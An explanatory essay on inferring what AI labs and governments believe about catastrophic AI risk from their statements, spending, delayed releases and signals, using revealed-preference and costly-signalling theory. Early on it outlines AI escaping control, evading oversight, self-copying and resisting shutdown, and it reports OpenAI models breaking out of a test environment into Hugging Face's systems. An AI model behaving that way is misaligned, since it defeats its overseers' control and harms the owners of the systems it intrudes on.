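# Inferring what AI labs and governments really believe about catastrophic AI risk from what they do

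## What have AI companies and governments said about catastrophic risk?

AI companies and many governments have said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But the companies keep building more capable systems, and governments that have officially expressed this concern keep promoting the industry. Outsiders can't directly observe what the people in charge believe, but they can compare what those people say with what they do, including what they spend, whom they hire, when they hold a product back, and which promises they keep. An actor's stated belief is what it says it believes, and its revealed belief is the one that best explains its actions, given its aims and the limits it works under.

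Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes deaths or a loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Experts generally worry about two routes to it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People might use a very capable system as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or the system might slip out of human control. It might then evade oversight, copy itself and resist attempts to switch it off. The frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, are the companies closest to the problem. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of his rocket firm SpaceX.

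### The joint statements

On 30 May 2023, a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The signers listed in the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, as did two co-founders of xAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founding figures of modern AI research.

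Meta was the notable absence among the signatories, as the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, pointed out. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed either. LeCun has since left Meta but still thinks that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of the technology is the bigger danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Musk had signed a different letter two months before the statement, calling for a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The article also raised the suspicion, which has lingered since, that such warnings are marketing.

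People could sign the 2023 sentence for very different reasons, because it contains no probability, deadline or duty for signers. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still think it deserved the attention pandemics get. The Center for AI Safety said it published the sentence because people found it hard to voice such worries, and a short text would let them see how many others shared them. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the worry had become respectable by 2023, but we can infer little from them about how worried any one signer was.

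Governments followed five months later. At a British summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a common text, which the UK government (2023) announced on 1 November as a world first. The United States and China both joined, along with India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia; New Zealand added its name a year later. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable general-purpose models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and gave as one reason for alarm that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

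The governments made modest commitments. They agreed to study the risks together, build policies that could differ from country to country, and meet again in 2024, but no government bound itself to spend or forbid anything. In the same text, they asked for regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU backed joint safety testing with ten companies, including Meta and xAI. China, which had joined the earlier commitments, is not among the governments listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

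On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a much more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. More than 700 people signed at the launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the count later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

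*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, names no head of a frontier lab among the notable signatories. That alone is weak evidence of what lab heads believe. A ban would cut into the plans of companies that say they are building towards superintelligence, so a lab head could decline to sign whether he thought the danger slight or grave. Still, this text called for the labs to give something up, and the lab heads of 2023 are not on Hardin's list.

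The signers of the next statement, "Pacing the Frontier," all work at companies that build frontier models. It came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signers wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that work. As Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask any company to slow down now.

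akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the launch-day list, 267 of them anonymous, in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the site. By 2 August the list had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Amodei signed with four of his co-founders, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough tally that puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn headcounts. He found xAI conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

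The signers' published comments show that they signed the same statement for different reasons, so a signature reveals little about what a signer believes. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer that the labs design the tools themselves before Washington steps in. Both comments appear in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks that the world is in a deadly race and must slow down together to survive. Zvi thinks the statement is deliberately vague, and that this was the right choice because it attracted more signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research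 Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in disaster, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could cover both today's security breaches and the end of humanity.

Since then some lab leaders have become more specific. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei argued that the US government should have the power to halt development temporarily, and that Congress should stop labs for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* covers both essays. Meta's position has changed the most since 2023. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote the same month that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand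 times more capable than people in every field.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes both Wang and President Trump, who sounds far calmer. Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching, and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his preferred name for AI.) In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to a channel for AI incidents and to talks on "risks and benefits". That phrase appears in both governments' texts as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but neither quoted passage is as strong as the Bletchley wording. American state legislators have been blunter. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to eliminate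 the risk of a catastrophe from their rush to build.

### The numbers

Lab leaders have also given their best guesses at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, a figure insiders call p(doom). Some use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and the chance that they go really, really well at 75%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that exchange and a figure from Musk as high as 20%. In July 2025, after releasing his company's Grok 4 model, Musk said that the outcome would most likely be good and that, if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no number that year, but he called himself an optimist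 and the underlying risk "actually pretty high".

Altman's view has been harder to determine. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. In September 2026, when an interviewer asked him about a 10% chance of extinction, he replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, that "10 or eight or six" made no difference, and that companies and governments must act so as to run none of those risks. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) reports the exchange. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* includes the 2015 remark in its report on a November 2026 lawsuit, in which nonprofit groups sued five developers to block their work. The groups cite the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's 25% estimate, to show that the companies know their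 work is dangerous.

The 10% in that interview question came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on whether AI systems will do what people intend) but ranks below its top executives. That same month, he wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. The figure was his own, not the company's, and he rated the risk from today's models as low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. Prothom Alo misreported the timeframe as "by decade's end", about six years sooner than Hubinger's.

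Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support any of these figures and that expressing them as percentages gives them unearned authority. Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, similarly says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. LeCun calls every estimate wild and considers doom much less likely than nuclear war, while the median answer in one survey of AI researchers is around 10%. The criticism is fair if the figures are forecasts, but they are still usable as statements of belief. Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% refer to different outcomes, though, so they don't show which man is more worried. Giving a number also takes no more commitment than expressing concern in words.

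### Why it matters who believes what

Two labs can sign all of these texts and keep building AI for opposite reasons. A sceptic thinks the danger is small, so it sees no harm in signing and no reason to stop. A free-rider thinks the danger is large but leaves precautions to others, since everyone benefits from a lower chance of disaster, including those who did nothing to reduce it.

Some invented figures make the difference plain. Suppose there are two labs, a catastrophe would cost each of them 100, and pausing costs the lab that pauses 15. Suppose too that each lab, by racing, contributes half of the total risk. A frightened lab puts that risk at 20% if both race, 10% if only one does and nothing if both stop. Its expected losses are then:

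| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Frightened lab races** | 20 | 10 |
| **Frightened lab pauses** | 25 | 15 |

The frightened lab loses less by racing whatever its rival does, but it would rather both paused (a loss of 15) than both raced (a loss of 20). This is the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios drew when the July letter came out. A sceptical lab that puts the risk at 2% also races, but it wouldn't want a deal, because it would lose 15 in a joint pause to avoid an expected loss of 2.

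The sceptic needs evidence that raises its estimate of the risk, such as test results, incidents or research. The frightened lab already has a high estimate and needs an enforceable agreement, because it would gain by breaking a mere promise once its rival had stopped. Evidence alone may not be enough for the sceptic either. If new findings raised its estimate from 2% to 20%, it would be in the same position as the frightened lab and would keep racing. On these figures, a lab would stop on its own only if it put the risk above 30%, which is higher than any estimate from a lab leader quoted above.

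Amodei now holds that the voluntary steps companies agreed in September cannot ensure compliance and that only law can, according to El Balad's *OpenAI and Anthropic call for controls on developing superintelligent AI models*, a report in Arabic. One would expect this position from a lab that fears catastrophe, but it does not prove that fear, because a lab that doubted the risk might ask for the same law if it expected the rules to burden smaller competitors more.

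Governments face the same choice of remedy when dealing with each other and with the labs. If officials mistake a free-rider for a sceptic, they will commission more studies to persuade a company that already agrees with them, and the company won't change its behaviour. If they mistake a sceptic for a free-rider, they will negotiate limits with a party that sees no reason for any and will probably accept only those that don't require it to give anything up.

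## How can an action show what someone believes?

In the two-lab example, the frightened lab and the sceptical lab both race, so an outsider who sees only the racing can't tell them apart. The outsider needs a way to infer beliefs from actions, which economists, philosophers and statisticians have been developing since the 1920s.

### Choices, beliefs and values

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their purchases, an approach now called revealed preference. Economists had been explaining purchases by the satisfaction people got from goods, which nobody could measure. Under Samuelson's approach, if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. If she is consistent, she won't later buy the other basket while the preferred one is still within her budget. The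 inference is simple because the shopper knows what is in both baskets. A lab deciding whether to delay a model doesn't know how either choice will turn out, so its decision depends on both how likely it thinks a disaster is and how bad it would find one.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had already tackled that harder case in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road and sees someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. How far he will walk to ask depends on how unsure he is. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by an hour, and he would go at most six minutes out of his way to ask. Then he is treating the chance that he is wrong as one in ten, because six minutes is a tenth of an hour.

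That sum works only if we know how much time he would lose on the wrong road. A traveller who stood to lose two hours, and who put the chance of error at 5%, would also walk six minutes. Ramsey therefore measured beliefs and values together. He first looked for a proposition that the person thought equally likely to be true or false, and whose truth didn't matter to her in itself. Even gambles on that proposition let him place prizes on a scale, because a prize she likes exactly as much as an even gamble between two others must lie halfway between them. He could then use the scale to work out her confidence in anything else from the odds she would accept. The statistician Leonard Savage generalized this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a short list of consistency rules acts as if she had one set of probabilities and one scale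 of values.

To infer people's beliefs from their choices, Savage assumed that a prize is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. This assumption fails badly for catastrophes. Nobody can collect winnings from a bet on human extinction, so a lab head who refuses to bet on it at 50 to 1 hasn't shown that he thinks it unlikely. If a prize's value can depend on the outcome, an observer can assume that someone gives an outcome a higher probability but values everything in it proportionally less, and still predict exactly the same choices.

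One action can fit many pairs of beliefs and aims, which is called the identification problem. A choice shows the probability multiplied by the stakes, but not either one separately. A company that would pay at most $1 billion to remove some danger may see a 1% chance of losing $100 billion or a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, and its accounts would look the same in both cases.

### What spending implies about probability

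An outsider who can estimate the stakes can still put a limit on the belief. Let p be the probability that the actor gives to a disaster, L the loss it would suffer, and C the cost of a precaution that removes a fraction e of the risk. Without the precaution, its expected loss is pL. With the precaution, it pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − e)pL. Buying makes sense only if

C + (1 − e)pL ≤ pL, which simplifies to p ≥ C/(eL).

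Suppose a lab spends $0.5 billion on safety work that it expects to remove a fifth of the risk. If it counts only the $100 billion its owners would lose, then p, the probability it assigns to catastrophe, is at least 0.5/(0.2 × 100), or 2.5%. If it counts $10 trillion of losses to society, p is at least 0.5/(0.2 × 10,000), or 0.025%. The same spending is weaker evidence of worry when a lab counts everybody's losses, because such a lab will pay to avoid even a remote disaster.

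The bound is just as sensitive to e. If the lab expected the same work to remove only 2% of the risk, the bound based on its own $100 billion would rise to 25%. Companies rarely publish estimates of e, so outsiders have to guess. The formula also assumes that the lab judges a gamble by its average result. People who insure their houses pay more than their average loss, and a cautious lab might do the same, so its true p could be lower than the bound.

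Safety work can also earn money. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that people in the field debate whether training models on human ratings of their answers, one of the company's main techniques, "really" counts as safety research, since it also makes the product more valuable. (Anthropic thinks it does.) If $0.4 billion of the lab's $0.5 billion comes back as ordinary business value, only $0.1 billion can be attributed to fear of catastrophe, and the bound falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. If all of it comes back, the spending gives no bound.

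A lab's refusal of the same precaution shows that it puts the risk below 2.5% only if the lab would bear the loss itself and could have bought the precaution. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and the rest of a $10 trillion disaster would fall on other people. An observer who assumed that the lab cared about the whole $10 trillion would conclude from its refusal that it put the risk below 0.025%. But a lab that cared only about its own $100 billion would refuse at any risk up to 2.5%, a hundred times higher.

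An outsider can also learn little from a refusal unless the lab thinks the precaution would work. Suppose the lab thinks rivals would fill any gap it left, so that holding back would remove only 0.4% of the risk. C/(eL) is then 125%, so the refusal is consistent with any belief about the risk. In the two-lab example, pausing meant giving up 15 to halve the risk of losing 100, so the same formula gives the 30% threshold. If a lab in that position races, an outsider can conclude only that it puts the risk below 30%.

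A lower and an upper bound together are much more useful than either alone. If the lab buys the $0.5 billion precaution but turns down another that would cost $2 billion and remove a further tenth of the risk, then its p lies between 2.5% and 20%, counting only its own $100 billion loss. Outsiders seldom see such a clear pair of decisions.

### How much one action should change an observer's mind

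Often C, e and L are each too uncertain for the bound to be useful. An observer can then compare how probable the action would be if the lab were worried with how probable it would be if the lab weren't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' rule the observer's new odds are the prior odds multiplied by that ratio. For example, an observer who thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is seriously worried has prior odds of 3 to 7. The probabilities below are invented.

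| What the observer sees | If the lab is worried | If it is not | Likelihood ratio | New belief that it is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a safety policy | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| It gives up a profitable release | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |
| It gives up no release | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |

Nearly every worried lab would publish the policy, but most unworried labs would too, so publishing it raises the observer's probability that the lab is worried only from 30% to 39%. Giving up a release is much less common, even among worried labs, but it raises that probability much more. If a lab doesn't give up a release, the probability falls only to 21%, because most worried labs don't give one up either.

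The ratios depend on the observer's own judgement. Someone who thinks that unworried labs hold back products for ordinary business reasons 30% of the time would get a ratio of 1.3 from a cancelled release and end at 36%. Many arguments about labs' sincerity are disagreements about how often unworried labs hold back products. Observers also cannot multiply ratios together unless each action is independent evidence. If the same communications team wrote the safety policy and the chief executive's speech about it, the speech adds almost no evidence.

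### Talk, signals and indices

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that it can still carry some information. In the paper's model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only the rough range in which the truth lies.

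Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the government thinks every value equally likely. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the lab wants them looser by 0.1. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rules and the rules it wants. The most the lab can credibly say is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The government sets its rules at the middle of whichever range it hears, 0.35 or 0.85. A lab whose model sits at exactly 0.7 would like rules at 0.6, halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which message it sends. With a safer model it prefers to say "below", and with a more dangerous one "above". The government couldn't trust finer reports, because the lab would understate the danger. If the lab wanted the rules looser by 0.25 or more, the government could learn nothing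 from what it said.

The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases. A fully honest exchange is possible when the two sides want the same thing, and the listener can learn nothing from talk when one side's gain is always the other's loss. A warning about AI should therefore be stronger evidence of belief when it hurts the speaker. It is hard to say whether a warning hurts a lab head, because it may lead to regulation of the company but may also advertise the power of its product. An observer who doesn't know whether the speaker gains or loses can't tell whether to discount the warning or give it more weight.

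Lying can sometimes be punished, however. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theorists have studied one of two extremes: cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Statements by labs mostly fall between the two. A false claim about a test result could end in court, but it would be very hard to prove that a chief executive who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% privately thinks it is 2%.

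In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how actions can convey information that words can't. Employers in his model can't tell able applicants from less able ones. An able worker is worth 2 to them and a less able one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, the able worker studies, because he spends 0.75 to gain 1. The less able worker doesn't, because he would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Education therefore distinguishes the two even if it teaches them nothing useful. This works because education costs the less able worker more, and a high cost alone would not be enough. Delaying a release can distinguish a worried AI lab from an unworried one in the same way. The worried lab values the lower chance of disaster it gets in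 return for the lost revenue, so it gives up less on balance than an unworried lab would.

Scholars of war have studied a similar problem, how governments can tell which threats are bluffs. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state could make its commitments believable by tying its own hands, as Reiter recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares this with a second method, sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat and will lose support at home if they don't carry it out. They sink costs when they spend money in advance, for instance by mobilising troops.

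A lab that pledges to pause is trying to tie its hands, but the pledge is only as credible as the penalties that customers, staff, courts or regulators will impose for breaking it. A lab that builds an expensive testing facility has sunk the cost, whatever it does afterwards. But the leaders in Fearon's model were trying to show how much they cared about an issue, not how probable they thought a disaster was. To infer that probability from how much someone cares, an observer still has to make assumptions about the stakes.

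In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a different distinction, between signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act that a deceiver can produce as easily as an honest actor. An index is conduct that is too difficult to fake, or too closely tied to what the actor is or plans to do. A lab's blog post about safety is a signal. Internal emails that a court forces into the open are closer to an index, and so is the way a lab divides scarce computing power when it doesn't expect outsiders to find out. An index can lose its value, because once a lab learns that outsiders are watching how it divides its computing power, it can start dividing it to influence them.

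### The delayed release of Claude

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied this theory to AI in a report called *Decoding Intentions*. The report defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. Strictly, that definition covers only tied hands, since a sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender backs down. But the report used four mechanisms. The political scientist Kai Quek had added two of them to tied hands and sunk costs in 2021, according to PoliSciData's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms Reveal Credibility Boost Beyond Sunk Costs*.

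| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it backs down | Public commitments to test models; votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration rules; large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment runs | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the chips in data centres |
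| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover them | Models whose workings people can interpret; helping to develop AI investment standards |

Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of a lab's beliefs if a company unworried about catastrophic risk could expect to recover them too. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments.

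The report's main example of a company sending a costly signal was Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic trained the first version in spring 2022 and wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. CSET argued that by waiting for a rival to go first, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The report classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. It judged OpenAI's publication of a system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks, to be a weaker signal of commitment to safety.

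Amodei has since said on a podcast that Anthropic delayed releasing Claude because it feared starting an arms race, according to NDTV. He said that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, and that the world probably gained a few months. Some commenters on AI safety forums doubt even that much, because they suspect that people at OpenAI had already heard what Claude could do. Even if they are right, one would need to know what Anthropic expected the delay to achieve to judge what it believed. Any restraint was short-lived, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the judgement that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

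The report also caused trouble at OpenAI, because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on OpenAI's board. Altman phoned her to say the paper "could cause problems" while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's data collection. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write the board an apology, which Altman accepted. He then emailed OpenAI executives that he had reprimanded her. People with knowledge of the calls said he also told other directors that Tasha McCauley, a fellow board member, wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called that "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. These details come from the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the New York Times article *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

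On 16 November 2023 the board voted to dismiss Altman. He was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The paper did not get him fired. In 2024 Toner said that he had lied to other directors to push her out after it appeared, but that the board was already talking seriously about dismissing him (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she described "a pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026). Altman reportedly conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and called the discussions a normal boardroom debate (The Decoder, *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*).

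We can't tell from this whether CSET read the Claude delay correctly. The quarrel does show that OpenAI's chief executive thought a comparison of two labs' signals could hurt his company, so labs have a reason to manage the signals they send. The launch of ChatGPT also doesn't prove that OpenAI was unworried, because a lab could think that a 2022 chatbot was harmless but that its successors might be deadly.

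### Four tests

An observer can ask the same four questions about any action. The Claude delay does well on some and poorly on others.

1. Is it costly? The relevant cost is the one the actor expected when it acted, minus whatever it expected to get back. Amodei called the delay expensive after ChatGPT had become a sensation. In mid-2022 nobody knew that the public would flock to a general-purpose chatbot, so Anthropic may have thought that it was giving up much less.

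2. Would an unworried actor do it too? Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 and hadn't put it on general release when ChatGPT came out. A company can hold back a chatbot simply because it makes things up and might embarrass its owner. The more common such delays were among companies with no particular fear of catastrophe, the closer the likelihood ratio for Claude falls to 1.

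3. Did the actor have a choice? Conduct that a law, a court or an empty bank account forces on a lab reveals little about its beliefs, and neither does its failure to do something impossible. The delay does well here, since no regulator was keeping Claude off the market. The release in March 2023 is harder to read, because a rival's product was already out and further waiting would have done less to prevent a race.

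4. Can it be faked? Claude's release date is a matter of public record, but the training date and the motive rest on Anthropic's word. The company published its explanation only in March 2023, when it was starting to offer Claude to customers and had every reason to look careful. Internal messages from 2022, in which staff argued about the release without expecting outsiders to read them, would be much better evidence than the essay or the podcast.

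## Which actions show belief that AI is powerful, and which show belief that it is dangerous?

CSET treated Anthropic's delay of Claude as a signal of concern because the delay cost Anthropic money. Labs spend far more on making AI more capable, but that spending signals a belief that AI is powerful, meaning that it will be extremely capable and valuable. Believing that AI is dangerous means believing that it may cause a catastrophe. An actor can hold either belief without the other, and each combination predicts different conduct.

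| | Thinks the danger is low | Thinks the danger is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks AI will be powerful** | Buys computing power, pays heavily for researchers, releases models as soon as they will sell, resists costly safety rules | Buys the same computing power but gives up revenue for precautions, or refuses to build at all; wants limits that also bind rivals |
| **Thinks AI will be weak** | Treats AI as ordinary software, signs small contracts, stays out of the boom | Tries to keep unreliable AI out of weapons and power grids, but doesn't worry about bigger models |

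Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has talked like someone who thinks AI is powerful but not dangerous. He told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never once worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven. Few people hold the opposite view, that AI is mediocre but dangerous. Someone might hold it if they feared that generals would put AI in charge of missiles despite its flaws.

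Belief that AI is both powerful and dangerous is harder to recognise from actions, because two people who hold it may want different things. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone, but has dismissed attempts to prevent this as "speciesist" because he sees superintelligence as the next step in evolution. If this is right, he believes in the danger and still wouldn't support precautions against it.

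### What the spending shows

Anthropic's figures are unusually detailed because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and at that pace it would take about 13 years of revenue to cover these commitments. It agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

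Companies sign such contracts only if they expect enormous demand for AI. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so if demand fell short, it couldn't pay most of the bill, and its suppliers would bear much of the loss. The contracts are therefore evidence that the suppliers, as well as Anthropic, believe AI is powerful. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell AI chips, also joined a $26 billion private investment in Anthropic alongside the share sale. That is weaker evidence, because some of their money may come back to them as orders.

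*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who put the big American technology firms' capital spending on AI and the industry's own forecasts into a model of the economy. Wachter and Wachter conclude that the spending implies expectations of high growth, with great uncertainty.

Heavy spending on AI is weak evidence that a lab believes AI is dangerous. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a lab believes only that AI is powerful, a 30% chance that it believes AI is both powerful and dangerous, a 25% chance that it believes neither and a 5% chance that it believes only that AI is dangerous. She then learns that the lab has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres. She thinks a lab that believes AI is powerful would do this 80% of the time, and any other lab 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule,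 her probability that the lab believes AI is powerful rises from 70% to 95%, but her probability that it believes AI is dangerous rises only from 35% to 42%. Even that small rise occurs only because she already thought the two beliefs tend to go together. If she thinks fear would hold some labs back, so that those with both beliefs spend this much only 60% of the time, her probability that the lab believes AI is dangerous stays at 35%.

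A company that offers an AI researcher a fortune expects their work to earn more than that, which suggests it believes AI is powerful. It could make the same offer whether or not it thought the work might end in disaster.

The contracts do make future caution more expensive, and so better evidence that a company believes AI is dangerous. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. He also said that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise was easy to make, but stopping work for several months with $69.8 billion of bills falling due would be very hard to explain unless the company was frightened.

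### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many critics think that labs warn of catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when AI insiders talk about extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the case more gently in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a customer who believes that AI could wipe out civilisation will easily believe that it can do routine tasks like answering email. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, because he thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement.

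The listener may also trust the speaker more. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a columnist cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that people, especially educated or sceptical ones, are more easily persuaded by someone who admits the weaknesses of his own case. She also recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that when it later released the model, the only result was greater curiosity about the company.

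Critics also point to the timing of the warnings. Hubinger gave his extinction estimate in September 2026, and Anthropic published its prospectus in October and raised a record $81.3 billion in November. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, suggested that investors may now value a company more if its models seem more dangerous, because they take danger as a sign that it is ahead. She also said that many of the people giving the warnings are probably worried, according to a Chinese account of the discussion, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). The timing is weak evidence, because labs have raised money almost continuously since 2023, so nearly any warning would have come shortly before a deal.

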